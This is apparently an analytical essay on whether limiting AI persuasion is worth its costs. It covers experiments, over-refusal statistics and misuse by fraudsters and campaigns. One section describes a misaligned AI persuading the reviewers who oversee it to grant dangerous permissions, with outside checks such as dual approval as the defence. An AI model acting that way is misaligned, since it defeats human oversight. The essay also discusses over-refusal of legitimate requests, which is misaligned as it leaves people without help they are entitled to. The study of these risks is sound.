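Telling people a model's goal can make it less persuasive without changing what it writes. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults discussed policy with the same campaigning chatbot. The chatbot moved people's views by 12.6 points with no notice and by 13.1 points when a label identified it as AI. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

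The people who saw these instructions argued back more and rated the chatbot as more manipulative and about 5 points colder. They didn't leave early, so they had the same chance to learn, but nobody tested whether they learned anything. A health department with sound advice might face the same distrust. But its notice wouldn't reveal a hidden goal, and learning of one may explain part of the drop. In the conspiracy experiment, where participants were simply told that the AI would try to change their minds, belief still fell by 9.1 points, not detectably less than the usual 10.9.

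Warnings about a model can reduce more than its persuasiveness. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that people who were led to see a chatbot as politically biased found it less persuasive. They were also less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, and trusted chatbots slightly less to give reliable information. If the warning is unfair, these people lose a source of honest explanation.

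### When changing someone's mind is part of the help

In health care, understanding is often only the first step. In experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* found that people understood what they had looked up better with ChatGPT than with Google. But a man who knows that his blood-pressure tablets prevent strokes, and still doesn't take them, gains little from another explanation. He may need help deciding when to take them, or a reminder that he wants to see his daughter graduate.

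Planning of this kind was also among the best ways to get people to sign petitions. Unlike the people asked to sign, the patient chose the goal. Training a model never to use such techniques would make it worse at helping people do what they have already decided to do. Allowing the techniques only when users ask for help with their own goals would avoid much of that loss, though a campaigner could pose as such a user.

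Tutors have to change minds, for example when a pupil thinks that heavy stones fall much faster than light ones. A training reward that penalized every shift in belief would punish good teaching, so the penalty should apply only to shifts in disputed opinions, such as whether 68 is a fair pension age. Tutors also persuade pupils to try one more problem. A model could tutor almost as well without stored user data, but not without the ability to infer a pupil's mistake.

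### Refusing too much

Refusals don't affect the quality of the explanations a model does give, but they can block requests that should have been allowed. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) collects safe requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a frozen computer program, and Llama 2 refused many of them. A model that refuses persuasion requests is prone to the same mistake, because "help me convince my father to see a doctor" looks much like a request for targeted persuasion.

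Even a fairly accurate filter could refuse more legitimate requests than bad ones. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests break a rule against campaigning, and the filter catches 90 per cent of them but blocks 5 per cent of the other 980. It would refuse 18 requests that break the rule and 49 that don't, so about three quarters of its refusals would be mistakes. Anthropic's old campaigning ban also led to refusals of legitimate requests, although its recent models made almost no such errors on the company's own election test.

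The following table sets the measured effects beside costs that are only inferred.

| Limit | Measured effect on persuasion | Other measured effects | Inferred cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, slow replies | 4.2 pp lower | Felt learning and argument strength 11.8 points lower | Fewer examples and caveats |
| A third fewer claims | No detectable loss against conspiracy theories | None | Little, if the right facts remain |
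| No stored user data | About 0.4 pp lower | People found advice on relationships just as useful | Tutors must ask again what a pupil knows |
| Instruction to inform, not persuade | No detectable loss against conspiracy theories | Less rapport, similar evidence | Little |
| Training for a colder style | None measured | From 3 pp more errors to 13 pp fewer | Less encouragement for pupils and patients |
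| Required counterarguments | None measured in chatbots | None | Better explanations of disputes, but false balance on settled facts |
| Disclosure of aim and instructions | 6.8 pp lower | Rated colder and more manipulative | Distrust of honest campaigns |
| Refusal | Varies with the topic and model | Few errors on Anthropic's own election test | Blocked speeches, essays and personal advice |
| Removal from the parameters | None measured | None | Worse at anticipating objections and choosing examples |

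### An experiment that could decide the question

Nobody has yet weakened a model's persuasion and then tested how well people understand its explanations. Researchers could make several variants of one model, each restricted in one way. They would randomly assign people to a variant and to one of two tasks, in which the model either explains the pension bill or campaigns for or against it. A control group would chat about something else.

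Everyone would rate the bill before and after the conversation and then take a quiz written by pension specialists. The quiz should cover facts that help each side, so that people who heard a one-sided account couldn't get full marks. Other specialists would score the model's arguments without knowing which variant wrote them, and would deduct points for hiding important counterarguments.

Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the persuasive effects of the original model and a variant when they campaign. Let $U_0$ and $U_1$ be how much their explanations raise quiz scores above the control group's. The ratio of persuasion lost to comprehension lost is

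$$S = \frac{(P_0-P_1)/P_0}{(U_0-U_1)/U_0}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the limit removed the same share of both. The higher the ratio, the less comprehension people lose for each reduction in persuasion. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Variant | Persuasive effect | Quiz gain | Argument quality (0 to 10) | Persuasion lost | Comprehension lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
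| Original | 12 pp | 30 points | 7 | | | |
| Short and slow | 8 pp | 24 points | 6 | 33% | 20% | 1.7 |
| Required counterarguments | 6 pp | 28.5 points | 7 | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| Trained to persuade less | 3 pp | 12 points | 3 | 75% | 60% | 1.25 |

The last variant is the least persuasive, but mainly because training made it worse at everything. The counterargument variant looks much better, but its ratio is sensitive to small differences in comprehension loss. If comprehension had fallen by 1 per cent instead of 5, the ratio would have been 50. Researchers should report both losses with their margins of error, and decide beforehand how large a loss of comprehension they would accept.

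The experiment would have to be large. The margin of error in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study implies that people's final ratings, after adjustment for their first ones, have a standard deviation of roughly 20 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point difference in persuasion, each group would need about

$$n = \frac{2 \times 20^2 \times (1.96+0.84)^2}{2^2} \approx 1{,}570 \text{ people}.$$

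An experiment with four variants and two tasks would therefore need about 12,500 people, plus a control group. It would be expensive, but smaller than the largest persuasion experiments so far.

In a second round, researchers would test whether the ability had really gone by telling each variant to ignore its limit, retraining it briefly on persuasive text and measuring it again. They would also have the original model and a variant trained for accuracy argue for one true claim and one false claim about the bill, and correct the false claim afterwards.

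If persuasion is inseparable from general competence, any loss of persuasion that survives the second round should come with a similar loss of comprehension, giving a ratio near 1. If it is a separate skill, some variant should stay at, say, 3 pp after retraining while its quiz gain remains close to 30 points. If developers can change only willingness, that variant might begin at 3 pp but would return to about 12 once researchers got past its unwillingness, and its explanations would be as good as before. If persuasion can be separated by truth, training should cut the effect of the false claim from perhaps 10 pp to 3 but leave the effect of the true claim at 12 and the quiz scores unchanged.

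## Whether limiting AI persuasion is worth its cost

Even if a limit halved a model's persuasive effect in the experiment and barely reduced readers' comprehension, a developer would have to decide whether to use it. That decision depends on how much harm persuasive models do and how much of it the limit would prevent, weighed against what people would lose.

### Influence for whoever has the best model

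Hackenburg and colleagues worry that access to the most capable AI could decide contests of persuasion such as elections, lobbying and fundraising, so that a campaign beats rivals who have a stronger case or better speakers. In their 2026 experiments, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a policy ended up supporting it after talking with a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders.

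Burtell and Woodside expect persuasive power to shift towards those with AI expertise, money, personal data and few legal restrictions. Money already helps, but a campaign that relies on volunteers also needs people who believe in it. If anyone can buy persuasion from an AI company, money might be enough. Burtell and Woodside also worry that a system that talks with millions of people at once could change public opinion before political institutions have time to respond.

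Cheap persuasion could also spread influence more widely. In *Import AI 462*, Jack Clark quotes the 2026 study on the possibility that the technology might help public defenders, small charities, local activists and people who represent themselves in court, and on the possibility that it might give powerful groups even more influence. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees risks in leaving the choice to the market, which would make advertising far more effective. He also sees risks in giving governments sole control, which authoritarian ones could use to stay in power.

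A limit could therefore concentrate influence further if it applied to ordinary customers but not to governments or the developer's own staff. Burtell and Woodside similarly argue that banning commercial use may shift persuasive power towards states and criminals.

The developer also already has people's attention, which most campaigns have to pay for. Hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. Companion chatbots hold attention even longer. Burtell and Woodside describe Xiaoice, a companion originally created by Microsoft, which averaged 23 exchanges per session, compared with nine when people text each other. They imagine a companion that asks what its user thought of a televised debate and then casts doubt on one of the candidates. Refusing campaign requests from customers wouldn't prevent this if the developer itself had set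 the goal.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what a few leaders could do with exclusive access to advanced AI. Seizing power has usually required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse. AI systems that did their jobs would remove the need for that cooperation. Persuasion is only one of the AI abilities the paper warns about, and it probably matters most while people still hold those jobs and a would-be dictator has to win them over.

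### Fraud

A human scammer can hold only a limited number of conversations at once, and a language model removes that limit. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarizes *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by a large international group of researchers. According to the summary, criminals increasingly use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and extortion. The review also finds that AI-generated content can change beliefs in experiments, but that there is still little evidence of it manipulating people on a large scale.

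The evidence of harm is stronger for fraud than for mass political manipulation, but limiting persuasion might do little against fraud. A fake video call from someone's boss works because the victim thinks it is real, and a model that argues badly can still help produce the call.

Scammers can also make up for a less persuasive model by contacting more people. Suppose a scam bot holds 10,000 conversations and one in 200 succeeds, for 50 victims. If a limit on persuasiveness cut the success rate by 30 per cent, the bot would get 35 victims, but it could get back to 50 by holding about 14,300 conversations. The extra conversations would cost the scammer little, as long as enough people reply. Limiting the number of messages an account can send might work better than making each message less persuasive.

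### Persuading the people in charge

AI safety researchers worry most about a model that persuades people without a human directing it to. Developers rely on people to review what AI systems do, investigate incidents and decide whether to release a model. A system whose goals differ from its developers' could try to convince those people that a fault is harmless or that the system should have more access. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this risk for people who audit AI systems. Reviewers often deal with a model through text, the medium in which models have out-persuaded experts.

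Auditors are harder to persuade than participants in an opinion survey. They know their subject, have reason to expect deception, and can inspect records and ask colleagues. The models' lead over human persuaders was also smaller, though still substantial, among listeners who knew more about the issue (5.4 percentage points against 7.0).

On the other hand, the system might need to succeed only once. If it had a 1 per cent chance of persuading a reviewer to grant a dangerous permission, and made 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be

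$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since a reviewer who catches one would probably warn the others. But the example shows why an average shift in opinion is a poor measure of this risk. Requiring two people to approve each permission separately would reduce the chance per attempt to 1 in 10,000 if their mistakes were unrelated, and the chance over 100 attempts to about 1 per cent.

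A system might also influence the people around the reviewer. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that it could influence someone through their close allies and social media as well as directly. The essay argues that the truth probably would not win out, because people have a poor record of changing their minds when those they trust believe otherwise. It also notes that a second AI can expose the first one's lies only if somebody has set it up to do so.

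In a reply that appears with the same essay in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, a reader objects that the problem is really a "temptation to defer on every strategy question due to AI competence", rather than persuasion. Training an AI to argue badly wouldn't remove the trust it had earned by being right, but engineers could still require evidence that they can check.

Refusals are a weak defence against a model that is trying to mislead its overseers, because it would not refuse its own attempt. Protection would require either removing the model's persuasive ability, which nobody has done, or imposing restrictions outside the model, such as a fixed format for its reports.

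### The 2026 elections and other evidence from outside experiments

If models are more persuasive than the best human persuaders available, some effect should show up in politics. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) looked for such an effect after the November 2026 US midterm elections and concluded that the models' success in experiments had not carried over to the real world.

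Campaigns spent at least 187 million dollars on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that and lost badly. The polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. If the advertisements had produced a late swing towards the Republicans, the polls might have underestimated the Republicans instead.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. AI-generated video advertisements may be no more persuasive than ones made with a camera. Their failure is little evidence about conversations, where models have been most effective. Polls also go wrong for many reasons, so a half-point effect in the Republicans' favour could easily be hidden by a four-point error in the other direction.

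Tadepalli's figures for text messages are more relevant, because a few campaigns used chatbots to canvass voters. One campaign reported that only 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied at all, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. Even if everyone who replied moved by 13 points, roughly the models' effect in experiments, average opinion among all 100,000 would move by

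$$0.017 \times 13 \approx 0.22 \text{ points}.$$

An effect that small could decide a very close race, but it is about a sixtieth of the effect measured in experiments, where nearly everyone takes part in the conversation because researchers pay them to.

Foreign influence operations have had similar trouble finding an audience. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, in which none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, so more successful ones may have gone unnoticed. The operations also used older models.

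Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, had made much the same argument in September in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). He thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs 48 to 75 dollars, including the cost of reaching people, compared with 100 dollars by traditional methods. For a million dollars, a campaign could therefore persuade about 13,300 to 20,800 voters instead of 10,000. This would be a large advantage in a close election, but far from the mass persuasion some people fear.

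Simon accepts that conversations can influence voters. He describes a study in *Nature* in which people in the United States, Canada and Poland talked with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. The conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, again mainly through relevant facts. But the researchers already had the participants' attention because they had recruited them.

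A third assessment came out between the other two. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) estimates that current AI is between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. The estimate covers much more than argument, including getting attention, building relationships and deceiving people. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, but is moderately uncertain because experiments may also understate what models can do.

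Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. By Linch's account, the model changed people's minds more often than 98 per cent of real users did. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash. In an earlier OpenAI test, where contractors rated arguments written for the same kind of forum, GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers.

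The two percentiles measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the lies added. But the result is a real-world case of successful AI persuasion. It also fits Simon's explanation, since people on that forum had asked for arguments. Linch adds that someone trying to cause serious harm would also lie, which researchers usually can't let their models do.

People's limited attention protects them much less against a chatbot they already use every day than against strangers, because they start the conversations with the chatbot themselves. Neither the midterms nor the influence operations tested that situation, and Tadepalli deliberately excludes the possibility of an AI that controls a platform.

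### How long the effect lasts

In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, about 15 per cent of the models' effect on political opinions remained up to ten months later (1.9 of the original 12.9 percentage points). In the earlier *Science* study, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. The studies used different models, so their results can't be read as a single decay curve, but together they suggest that much of the effect disappears early and the rest fades more slowly.

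GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect was still there after two months, possibly because they had learned a specific reason why the theory was wrong. A changed opinion about a pension bill may not last as long, because people hear new arguments from newspapers, colleagues and the next campaign, and may forget the figures that persuaded them.

The decline matters least when someone acts straight away. A scam victim can't undo a money transfer by changing her mind later, and a voter persuaded the night before an election votes before the effect has had time to fade. A campaign to change people's beliefs about immigration over several years would need repeated conversations with them. Nobody has shown whether these would maintain the full effect or whether people would tire of them.

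When the effects of persuasion fade, its benefits shrink as well as its harms. Someone who agrees in June to get a winter vaccine may no longer feel strongly about it in October. Fading is therefore a reason to expect AI persuasion to have less effect overall, but it doesn't imply that the harms are smaller relative to the benefits.

### What a limit would take away

Persuasion raised real money for Save the Children and made some people less confident in false conspiracy theories. Simon mentions helping people quit smoking as another possible use. Even a small effect could be worth having if each conversation costs a few pence. A health service can also reach people who have already come to it for help, while a stranger's political campaign first has to get people to reply.

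Limiting all AI persuasion would also hurt people who need help making a case. A tenant may be entitled to her deposit but unable to explain why, while her landlord can pay a lawyer. An AI that writes her a strong letter reduces the landlord's advantage. If the developer made the AI write weaker letters, the tenant would lose some of that help while the landlord still had his lawyer.

Unlimited AI persuasion could also damage honest argument. If people learn that anyone can produce a convincing case for anything, they may sensibly stop listening to arguments and look only at who is making them. An unknown researcher with good evidence would then find it harder to persuade anyone. This is speculative, but it means that honest argument could suffer whether or not AI persuasion is limited.

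People who want to do harm could avoid the limit by switching models. The reward-model experiments suggested that people can make a small open model nearly as persuasive as a large commercial one. The limit would therefore probably restrict careful users, such as charities, more than propagandists.

### Company frameworks and the law

OpenAI has changed its view of how serious the danger is. The original 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks from its models, tracked persuasion. The April 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI limited the framework to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and judged that persuasion didn't meet its criteria. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules on use and model behaviour and by investigating misuse.

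By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The company set a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the likely result.

In 2026, DeepMind researchers reported tests of manipulation with about 10,000 people in the UK, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. The model used manipulative tactics when told to, and it changed some people's beliefs and behaviour. How often it used the tactics didn't consistently predict how well they worked. Training a model to use these tactics less often might therefore improve its score for conduct without making it much less influential.

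The European Union's AI Act regulates particular uses of AI. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. This rule would allow an honest chatbot that argued for the pension bill, but not a fake information desk that tricked elderly people out of their savings.

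The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies when a developer is assessing a model. Companies that voluntarily sign its safety chapter agree to examine four specified risks: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of human control.

The two companies disagree partly because they ask different questions. OpenAI's test of severity makes sense if persuasion mostly causes many small harms that people can correct later. It makes less sense if persuading one official or engineer could make a disaster possible, though OpenAI could still classify that danger by what the person was persuaded to do.

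### A break-even test

A rough calculation shows which facts matter most to the decision. Let $H$ be the harm that persuasive misuse would cause without a limit, $c$ the share by which the limit cuts persuasion, and $s$ the share of misuse by people who can't switch to another model. Let $B$ be the total benefit of the model and $\ell$ the share of it that the limit destroys. If harm falls in proportion to persuasion, then

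$$\text{net gain} = H\,c\,s - B\,\ell.$$

Suppose the harm is 100 and the benefit 200, measured in the same unit, such as millions of pounds. Suppose also that the limit cuts persuasion by 30 per cent, about as much as short, slow replies did, and cuts the benefit by 5 per cent. All the numbers except the 30 per cent are invented.

| Share of misuse unable to switch | Harm averted | Benefit lost | Net gain |
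|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| 33% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 80% | 24 | 10 | +14 |

With these numbers, the limit does more good than harm only if more than a third of the misuse can't move elsewhere. One company acting alone will struggle to achieve that while others offer similar models. A rule for the whole industry could keep more people from switching, but people could still use open models they have already downloaded.

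An average share doesn't show which users switch to another model. Suppose professional operations cause 70 of the 100 units of harm and amateurs cause the other 30. If 10 per cent of the professionals' misuse and 80 per cent of the amateurs' stays on the limited model, the limit averts 0.3 × (7 + 24) = 9.3 units of harm. That is slightly less than its cost of 10 units, and most of the averted harm would have come from amateurs.

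Honest users can also switch to another model. If doing so for speeches and fundraising letters recovered half the lost benefit, the loss would be 5 units instead of 10, and the limit would break even if a sixth of misuse could not move to another model. But assuming that harm falls in proportion to persuasion may overstate the value of the limit. A scammer who contacts more people may do nearly as much harm as before, so a 30 per cent cut in persuasion might reduce harm by only 10 per cent.

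Rare disasters could outweigh everything else in the table. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a harm of 100,000 units adds 100 units to the expected harm, as much as all the ordinary misuse together. But nobody has a reliable estimate of that probability, and a limit designed for customers might not reduce it at all. Anyone who justifies a limit by the risk of disaster should explain how the limit would prevent one.

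The calculation is quite different when a model reports to its own overseers. If the restriction is outside the model's control, $s$ is 1, because the model can't switch to a more persuasive one. Engineers also lose little when its reports are short, list the evidence against its proposals and make no appeals for trust. If the expected harm were only 10 units and the benefit of these reports 20, the same 30 per cent cut would prevent 3 units of harm and lose 1 unit of benefit. A developer could adopt that limit and still let the public use the model to write a strong letter to a landlord.
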